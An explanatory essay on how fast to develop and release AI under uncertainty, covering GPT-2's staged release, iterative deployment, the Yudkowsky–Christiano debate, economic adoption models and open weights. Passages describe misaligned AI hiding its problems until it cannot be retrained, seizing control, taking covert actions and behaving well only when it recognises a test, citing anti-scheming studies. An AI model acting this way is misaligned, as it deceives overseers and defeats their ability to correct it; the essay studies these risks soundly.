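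Suppose the world already faces a 1 percent chance of ruin, which would cost 1,000,000, and only the finished project would remove that danger. Half the time, the pilot shows that the project will work, so running the pilot roughly halves the danger. The largest acceptable chance that the pilot itself causes ruin then rises from 0.004 percent to about 0.5 percent. The project's ordinary profit hardly affects this figure. The decision is now a comparison of two dangers, and refusing to run the pilot is no longer automatically the cautious choice.

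But the comparison works only if the project would reduce the existing danger and no safer method would do the same. If a year of research would make the pilot much safer, the firm should count only the danger of waiting that year, which may be small even when the danger of never acting is large. An advocate of going ahead has to estimate that yearly danger, which is often as hard to measure as the chance that the pilot causes ruin, because neither disaster has happened before.

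## 2019 to 2026: AI developers release in stages, and critics say the last stage cannot be repeated

In 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, began releasing GPT-2, a language model, in stages. The program was trained to predict the next word of a text, and it could continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse it, such as writing misleading news, impersonating others online and mass-producing abusive posts, spam or phishing messages. The company therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first.

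A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published in February had 124 million. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the announcement of the last version, with 1.5 billion, to November 5. In February, OpenAI had no such schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance in May and began to speak of a "staged release".

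### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that between stages OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the company found no sign that they were writing code to do it. By mid-May there was less of this discussion. The company couldn't monitor state agencies or sophisticated criminals in the same way, so its reassuring result covers only less skilled people.

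OpenAI also gave outside researchers private access to versions it had not released. At Cornell University, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized the largest version's text about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

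Watching the forums was dependent learning, because people could misuse a model only once they had access to it. But the Cornell and Middlebury researchers could study the largest version while it was still private. Like the separate research on wild plants that Fisher and Hanemann recommended, their work informed the decision before anyone took the irreversible step.

In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version just released, could still change its plan to publish the last one. OpenAI therefore held a real option, but it never had to show that it would stop. By November other organizations had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a full staged release. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, and Solaiman and colleagues mention students who published a similar model. The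 nine-month staged release gave people time to prepare, but OpenAI could not have kept the technology from them for much longer.

### The developer's case for learning by release

OpenAI later applied the same approach to successive generations of models through iterative deployment, which means releasing stronger AI systems over time and using experience with each to make the next safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, gives the company's reasons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.

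OpenAI thought it very difficult to plan for AGI "in a vacuum" because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It proposed to learn by running weaker systems in the real world, to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Gradual change would also give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that a developer that stopped building them would learn less about safety.

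If OpenAI was right about how it learns, these are good reasons for taking small steps. But in the same document it described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside", and staged commitment requires a bounded loss at each stage. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted. It did not specify what evidence would show such a shift, though it called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run.

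In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made explicit an assumption behind this policy by contrasting two views of progress toward AGI. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden leap, and developers can only practice for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of such caution. In the second view, which OpenAI had come to hold, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI said its options for a model too risky for ordinary release included testing it in a secure setting, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

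Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this history. He said that nothing about the release had assumed a sudden leap, and that the company had shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He was more concerned about the burden of proof, because he thought the post implied that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on a concern, and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping".

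Brundage criticizes the stopping rule. Adner and Levinthal had found that companies struggle to end projects because no number of failures proves that a project cannot succeed. A developer that continues until somebody proves there is danger has a similar problem, which is worse if the proof would be a catastrophe.

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. But OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from its old ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in its own post, where it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

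### The objection that only one try counts

The best-known objection to learning this way comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who restated it at length in 2022. It concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers can watch a weak system misbehave and correct it, but he argues that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill everyone or take permanent control, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. Developers therefore have to find their methods on systems too weak to do this, and those methods have to work the first time on a system that can. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had unlimited tries, and he considers the lack of a second try the main source of the danger.

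Engineers in other fields also apply lessons from small systems to large ones. Yudkowsky doubts that this will work for AI, because a more capable system has more courses of action. A system that cooperates only because nothing else would work may stop once it is capable enough to have an alternative. If it understands that its developers would retrain it for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. A correction that seems to work on weaker systems may only have taught them to hide the problem, or the problem may return when systems become more capable.

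Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces part of their online supplement. They call the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone "Before" and the period when it could "After". They argue that developers must align an AI Before, and that the alignment must still hold under the different conditions After. The book also compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is.

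In the pilot example, the pilot is worth running because it reveals whether the full project will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI system that can't cause ruin is a poor pilot for one that can. If they are right, the early stages give no warning, and the last stage is as dangerous as it would have been without the earlier ones.

### Replies from Christiano and the gradualists

Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and test how well they understand the inner workings of existing systems. He argues that they can study even deception in advance, and that solving it would let them study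 other problems they would otherwise miss.

Christiano also doesn't expect AI to go from weak to strong in a single jump. Developers train systems continuously as their abilities grow, so a method would have to keep working through many small changes. He thinks a system is unlikely to conceal great abilities for long, because training favors systems that display them. He also expects AI to help with alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks checking a proposed solution is much easier than inventing one, so people could use this help.

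This last hope is still unproven. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

Christiano still thinks a catastrophe could be an abrupt coup by AI systems, with no clear alarm. He also points out that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder but has less effect on the scientific one. The difficulty is then in meeting the fourth condition, because developers may have useful information and fail to act on it, much as Sony Ericsson's reviewers stopped looking for evidence against a product that was nearly finished.

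Collier made a related case against the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *More Was Possible*, she complained that they had not fully explained some of their premises. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, she added that humanity *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, and that the book had not adequately addressed this possibility. She suspected that the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. In the passage she was answering, the "it" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, so under that definition building weaker systems doesn't count as a try.

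Both can be right, because gradual progress gives developers many tries at weaker systems but still only one first try at a system that could cause ruin. How far the first dangerous system differs from the last harmless one matters more, as does whether people would notice problems in the harmless one. A commenter on the non-review suggests that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to replace it soon, and its failure would be a warning. The commenter adds that a system with a 95 percent chance of success would still face significantly new conditions.

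The non-review objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned. It argues that experience with AI so far doesn't support the picture of a ladder with a fatal top rung. That experience is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who had climbed only the lower rungs would have had the same good experience whether or not the top one explodes.

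The philosopher William MacAskill objected mainly to the book's confidence. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his critic suggested that nobody could be more than 90 percent sure that all would go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that he had been arguing against the book's much stronger claim. The difference matters less for a decision about staging, because even 10 percent is 2,500 times the largest acceptable chance in the pilot example, which was 0.004 percent when ruin meant a loss of 1,000,000. A developer could justify such a risk only if not building the system were about as dangerous.

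### What twenty safe releases would prove

Suppose a developer has released twenty models without a catastrophe. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n successes and no failures the chance that the next attempt fails is

1/(n + 2).

After twenty safe releases, the chance of a catastrophe on the next one is therefore 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent, and the chance of at least one in the next twenty is 49 percent. These figures are probably too high for a harmless product, because few people would start by assuming that a 90 percent failure rate was as likely as a 1 percent rate. Still, the rule shows that a short record can prove little about rare disasters.

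Even this holds only if each release had the same chance of failing. If the new model is so different that the earlier twenty releases count as only five comparable ones, the chance of failure rises to 1 in 7. If none is comparable, the formula gives 1 in 2, which is just its starting assumption.

A stronger model may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter for safety. If a model can't write working attack software, developers can't observe whether it would use such software against its operators. Developers also change their training methods and let newer models work for longer with less supervision. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before restoring limited use.

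OpenAI took this experience as support for iterative deployment, with some justification, since it had learned from a limited trial and stopped. But tests designed around earlier models had also missed something in a later one. A developer can rely on learning this way only while the failures its tests miss are small enough to survive.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Developers could rely less on past releases if they could test each new model thoroughly before release. That works only if the model behaves the same way during testing as after release, and some models can distinguish tests from real use.

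In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort records of AI conversations and tasks into tests and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models were asked directly, so the result does not show how often they make this judgment unprompted.

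OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, studied how such recognition affects behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they measured "covert actions", such as a model secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to consider written rules against this before acting. Across 26 kinds of test unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. These tests deliberately tempted the models to misbehave, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

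The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. OpenAI and Apollo found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. The two organizations could not rule out that part of the thirtyfold reduction came from models recognizing the tests, and nobody knows how much of it would remain in a setting the models took to be real.

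Models' ability to recognize tests also limits the value of running more of them. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those and passes every safe model. A model that passes has a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous, and passing a second, independent test lowers this to 0.1 percent. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognize any test of this kind and behave well during it. A model that passes one test then has a 5.8 percent chance of being dangerous, and passing a second lowers this only to 5.3 percent. A developer would do better to spend its money on tests that models can't recognize, or on ways to examine a model that don't depend on how it behaves.

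### Published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards if something goes wrong. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run it, because people can then copy the model, remove its safeguards with further training, and keep using it whatever the developer later discovers. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 at every stage, so it could have canceled later stages but could not have withdrawn the models it had already published.

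Outsiders may also release a model's weights before the developer is ready. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterward. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A staged release therefore also depends on keeping the weights secure until their planned publication.

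Publishing weights lets outside researchers study the model closely and lets small companies build on it without depending on a supplier. A developer can use Bernanke's principle to compare these benefits with the danger. Suppose publishing a year later would lose benefits worth 5, and there is a 10 percent chance that a year of hosted use will reveal a misuse that would do harm of 100 once the weights are public. Publishing now then carries an expected harm of 10 that waiting would avoid. This is more than the 5 lost by waiting, so the developer should wait. If the chance is only 2 percent, the expected harm is 2, and the developer should publish now.

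In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on publishing weights or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and prepare to act if they grew. It also wanted officials to count only the risk that published weights add to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools.

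Monitoring before restricting makes sense if models improve gradually and early misuse does limited damage. The government can then restrict the next model after seeing how people use the current one. But it can't recall a model once it is released, so the policy fails if the danger isn't apparent until a released model causes serious harm.

Federal policy has since moved further toward publishing model weights. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which the NTIA had written its report, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages developers to release open models. The plan also calls for the government to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, so part of the monitoring remains. There is less sign of the NTIA's third step, a readiness to restrict weights if the evidence warrants it.

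The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats this as a general problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that turn out not to work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that new AI systems can spread faster than a government can gather evidence about the old ones. The report also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so waiting may produce less evidence than governments expect.

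One of the two errors is easier to correct than the other. A government can repeal a reporting rule or testing requirement that proves useless, although companies will have spent money on it and officials may defend it. Nobody can withdraw model weights once thousands of people have copied them. This is a reason to adopt measures early if they are easy to reverse, especially if they produce evidence, as testing before publication does. It is a weaker reason for a long ban, because the benefits lost while waiting may be large, and some of those losses, such as lives a medical discovery would have saved, are also permanent.

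## 2022 to 2026: economic models of how fast to adopt AI while learning about its harms

Slowing AI adoption prevents some harm but gives up some benefit, and since 2022 economists have built models to find the pace that balances the two. In some models a single firm or government decides, and in others a government sets rules for firms that make their own choices. None of the models includes a rival racing to go first.

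### A firm that can deploy, pilot or wait

The five conditions hold best for a company adopting AI in its own business. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models such a company when the AI on the market is improving quickly. The company doesn't know how good next year's AI will be, but it will find out if it waits. It can't recover the cost of installing a system.

In the model, the company's yearly surplus is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. Today it can deploy, wait or run a pilot. If it deploys, it pays the full cost, starts earning and gains skill, but it benefits from only part of next year's improvement because its system is built around today's AI. If it waits, it pays nothing and decides next year. If it runs a pilot, it pays a little and earns nothing this year, but it gains skill and can still decide next year.

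Suppose it costs a company 100 to deploy AI. At the company's present skill, today's AI would earn it 50 a year, and next year's AI would earn it either 80 or 180 a year, with equal odds. A pilot costs 10. A year of either piloting or full use makes the company 20 percent more skilled, and a system installed today would gain a quarter of next year's improvement. The table ignores interest and anything after the second year.

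| Choice today | AI improves a little | AI improves a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 19 | 49 | 34 |
| Wait | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Pilot | −10 | 106 | 48 |

The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than 18, the value of the extra skill. It is better than deploying if a system installed today would capture less than about 40 percent of the improvement. Piloting is best when both conditions hold.

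Faster progress can strengthen the case for holding off, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. If next year's AI is better by 2 in both cases, the pilot gains 1.2 and waiting gains 1, but deploying today gains only 0.6.

This pilot makes the project more valuable if the company goes ahead but, unlike the pilot in the first example of a real option, doesn't reveal whether the project will work. The loss is still limited to the cost of the pilot. The model also assumes that the company always stops when it should, which the research on venture capital and product development gives reason to doubt. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the company.

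*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies option theory to the development of AGI. In the model, the project's value can rise suddenly after a breakthrough or fall suddenly after a backlash, such as the collapse in British AI funding that followed a critical report in 1973. The developer keeps paying for research until launching would be profitable enough. Gries and Naudé conclude that this may take too long and cost too much for most private firms, which would leave AGI to governments and a few very large companies.

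Gries and Naudé mention warnings that AGI could wipe out humanity, but in their model danger to the public matters only if it leads to regulation or a consumer backlash that reduces the developer's profit. The model could help a developer deciding how long to continue its research, but not a government deciding whether to allow the launch.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting to see whether disaster comes

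*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a government that takes into account the harm to everyone when deciding when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage forever.

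The government doesn't know whether the disaster will ever come. Each year without one makes it more confident that none will, so it adopts the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest. In the version of the model with equal productivity across sectors, a sector should adopt when

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N) ].

Here O and N are the sector's yearly outputs with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. ρ is the discount rate. μ is the probability the government currently assigns to a disaster coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Damage is δ times the new technology's output. The left side is the sector's gain this year from adopting, and the right side is its expected loss from being unable to switch back.

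In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The two technologies start out equally productive. The government initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will lead to disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and damage is uniformly distributed between one and five times output.

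Suppose the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and 30 years have passed without a disaster. The government's belief has fallen to 5.3 percent. If the old technology now produces 1, the new one produces 1.197, so adopting gains 0.197 this year. The chance that the disaster happens this year and traps a given sector is 5.3 percent × 5 percent × 50 percent, or about 0.13 percent. A trapped sector where damage is twice output loses old output worth 50 and suffers net harm worth about 85. Multiplying the total by 0.13 percent gives an expected loss of 0.18, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt. Where damage is three times output, the expected loss is 0.29 and the sector should wait.

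Repeating this for other years and sectors gives the share of the economy that should be using the technology.

| Years without disaster | Belief that it will come | Adoption if growth is 2.6% | Adoption if growth is 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology comes into use after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes longer to spread through the whole economy. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, and in a trapped sector it is permanent. At a 4 percent discount rate, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Most of the technology's benefits also come far in the future, so a delay of some years loses only a small part of them.

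This result holds only if damage is larger than output. If damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls toward zero because the value of permanent damage grows without limit.

Private firms will adopt too fast if they count only part of the damage. In one example, a firm counts only the square root of the damage, measured as a multiple of output, so it treats damage of four times output as twice output. After 30 years of growth at 2.6 percent, 92 percent of sectors would then be using the technology instead of 29 percent. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it can't do that, it could let firms in low-damage sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of the others until a fixed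 date.

Two assumptions about learning may make waiting look better than it is. The first is that information about the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. In the slower-growing case, society therefore becomes steadily more confident about the technology over 18 years without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, since people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. The second is that the yearly chance of disaster stays the same as the technology improves. A decade without a disaster from weak AI therefore counts fully as evidence about strong AI, even though stronger systems may bring new dangers.

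### Gans: when only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans changed the first of these assumptions in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He considers regulators who learn about AI's harms from its use in the real world (dependent learning). He finds that this generally favors faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and people can react to them. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

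Economic Policy's summary *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. If people can discover such harms only by using AI, delaying adoption gives up its benefits without producing the information that was supposed to justify the delay.

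In the previous example, if society learned nothing while it waited, it would still put the probability of disaster at 20 percent. With growth of 2.6 percent, the first sector would then adopt after 37 years instead of 18, and only because the technology had become so much more productive.

Society could instead use the technology immediately in the 1 percent of sectors where damage would be smallest. The expected loss from being unable to switch those sectors back would initially be about 0.25 percent of the economy's output each year. That loss may be acceptable if the trial produces the information society would otherwise wait for. If every sector could always switch back immediately, the formula would imply that the whole economy should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old.

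But suppose the trial had the same 50 percent chance of a disaster that trapped the entire economy. The expected annual loss would then rise from 0.25 percent to about 96 percent of output. So learning by use is a reason to run a trial only if the harm stays roughly in proportion to the trial's size. Gans seems to accept this limit in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

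Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide for each algorithm whether to release it immediately or test it in a restricted setting first. The regulator would then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, a tax on expected harm can't achieve the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

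### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. The firm learns about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, but it can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns. The firm also either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

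They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how large the technology may be at each date. The regulator sets it at the scale she would choose herself, given what she knows, and raises it as good evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm decides freely and pays no tax.

The firm can safely be left free to hold back below the cap because it is less cautious than society. Suppose the next increase in scale would gain 10 for both the firm and society if the technology is good, and lose society 10 but the firm only 5 if it is bad. Society should go ahead if the technology has more than a one-half chance of being good, but the firm will go ahead if the chance is above one third. If the firm holds back, it must think the chance is below one third, and society would also want to hold back. The danger is that the firm will go ahead when the chance is, say, 40 percent, and the cap limits how far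 it can go.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case outcome, whatever the firm knows and whichever preferences of this kind it has. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

They also prove that, when a technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only such rule a regulator would always want to keep. Under other rules, she might regret her promise once the technology had grown, and a firm that foresaw this could act early to influence her. This bears on the fourth condition, that the decision-maker can and will stop, because a rule the regulator has no reason to change is more credible than a promise to halt later against her own interests.

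"Worst case" here refers to what the firm knows and wants. The regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be bad and how much harm it would do, and in the model that harm is always finite. If she badly underestimates the harm, she will set the cap too high and may have no later chance to lower it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, since further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

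Their model can also include work that makes the technology safer, such as alignment research or new laws. The technology may then change from bad to good over time, though this happens more slowly at a larger scale. Going slowly becomes more valuable because it gives people time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

### Jones: how much risk growth could justify

In the models described so far, people survive a disaster. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption per person by about 10 percent and brings a fixed chance of extinction. Society knows this chance from the start, so it has nothing to learn and only has to choose when to stop using AI.

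In Jones's model, society should keep using AI as long as the yearly chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is less than the growth rate. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, the expected loss from a year of AI is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should use it. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, and at these rates they should stop using AI when that value reaches ten times their annual consumption.

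| Index of relative risk aversion | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost is 12 percent and society should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three indexes applies. Doubling the chance therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of growth to none. Jones says he made up both the 1 and 2 percent figures to show how the tradeoff works, and nobody knows the true chance.

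The index matters so much because, when it is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise well-being. With an index of 2 and Jones's other figures, even infinite consumption would raise yearly well-being by only a sixth. So society should refuse any one-time gamble on infinite consumption if the chance of extinction is more than 1 in 7.

The answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. Doubling a rich person's remaining years can be worth about twice as much to them, even though doubling their consumption may add little to their well-being. Suppose people have 40 years left and AI could give them 80. If they care only about their life expectancy, they should accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death, whatever their index. Jones therefore finds that large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI greatly reduces mortality.

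People would also disagree about the gamble because some are richer than others. Extra consumption matters more to the poor, so Jones expects them to accept more risk than the rich in exchange for higher living standards. But both groups would face the same risk of extinction, and no single level of risk can suit both.

### Bostrom: the lives that delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest argument that the prospect of longer lives justifies developing AI quickly. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Without a radical medical advance, everyone alive today will eventually die, and each year of delay means some of them will die before superintelligence could help.

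He takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only how a decision affects people who already exist. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence increases their life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere up to about 97 percent, assuming they have 40 years left without it and would live another 1,400 if all went well. This does not show that such a risk is acceptable, because the model leaves out who gains and who loses, and counts a person's thousandth extra year as much as the first.

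His later models account for progress in safety, a preference for earlier years over later ones, changes in the quality of life, and the assumption that each additional year is worth less than the last. He reports that high chances of catastrophe are often still worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best delay further.

The best length of delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces the danger. Suppose that launching now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, that 1 percent of the people alive today die in each year of delay, and that everyone alive at a successful launch gains the same long life. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by slightly more than 1 percent of its present level. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining danger each year, the best delay is seven years, by which time the risk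 is about 4 percent. If it removes only a fiftieth, it is best to launch at once, because the deaths during a year of delay would outweigh the reduction in risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a separate model around the unknown productivity of safety research.

For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". As a staged commitment, this puts the most important decision about whether to stop just before the end. By then developers can study the actual system instead of a weaker one, but a nearly finished product is harder to cancel. The argument also assumes that the finished system can do no great harm before its developers deploy it.

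When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he had set aside the impersonal view, which would seek to minimize the risk of extinction, and that a full judgment would need to consider other factors. A commenter on the post expected people to quote the paper in support of going faster, because they would remember its metaphors and forget its limits. The reply was that a person-affecting view could be part of a wider moral outlook, so it is worth knowing what it implies. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position AI accelerationism and found it abhorrent in present circumstances.

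### Facts and values

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about facts, which may differ from one harm to another. Schools may have to use AI before anyone can tell how it affects learning, while researchers can test a model before its release to see whether it helps people make weapons. Evidence could also show which systems people can withdraw. The yearly chance of extinction in Jones's model is also a factual question, but no one knows how to measure it.

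Evidence can't settle how much society should care about people who don't exist yet. In the example of the seven-year delay, each additional year of waiting meant the death of 1 percent of the people alive today. Someone who also counts all future generations might think a year's delay loses only a millionth of the total value at stake. With the same 20 percent danger, falling by a fifth each year, that person should wait 48 years. Someone who counts only people alive today should still wait seven, even if the two agree on every fact about AI.

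Some of the conflict is about both predictions and moral claims. Bostrom's recommendation depends on the prediction that superintelligence will extend lives enormously and on the moral claim that those extra years justify a risk that others never agreed to take. Someone who accepts his ethics may still reject his timing because they expect slower medical progress or think a safer method could save most of the same lives.

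The same concern for people alive today supports spending heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Even allowing that much of the spending might achieve nothing, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, including when he gives no weight to future generations.

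## 2025 to 2026: what rivals do to the value of waiting

Jones and Bostrom assume that whoever decides when to launch can wait without losing the chance. But AI companies and governments have rivals, so an opportunity may not last until they are ready to use it, and the fifth condition may fail. The fourth may also fail, because a developer that wants to stop may continue if it expects its rival to continue.

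### Two firms after one patent

Option games are models that combine options with competition. The project in the earlier example costs 100, and a lone firm should begin it only once it is worth 200. If the first of two firms to invest gets everything, each wants to invest just before the other. A firm that waits for 200 loses the project to a rival that invests at 199, and the same reasoning applies at every lower value until the project is worth barely more than 100. Waiting then has no value, and the textbook rule is correct again.

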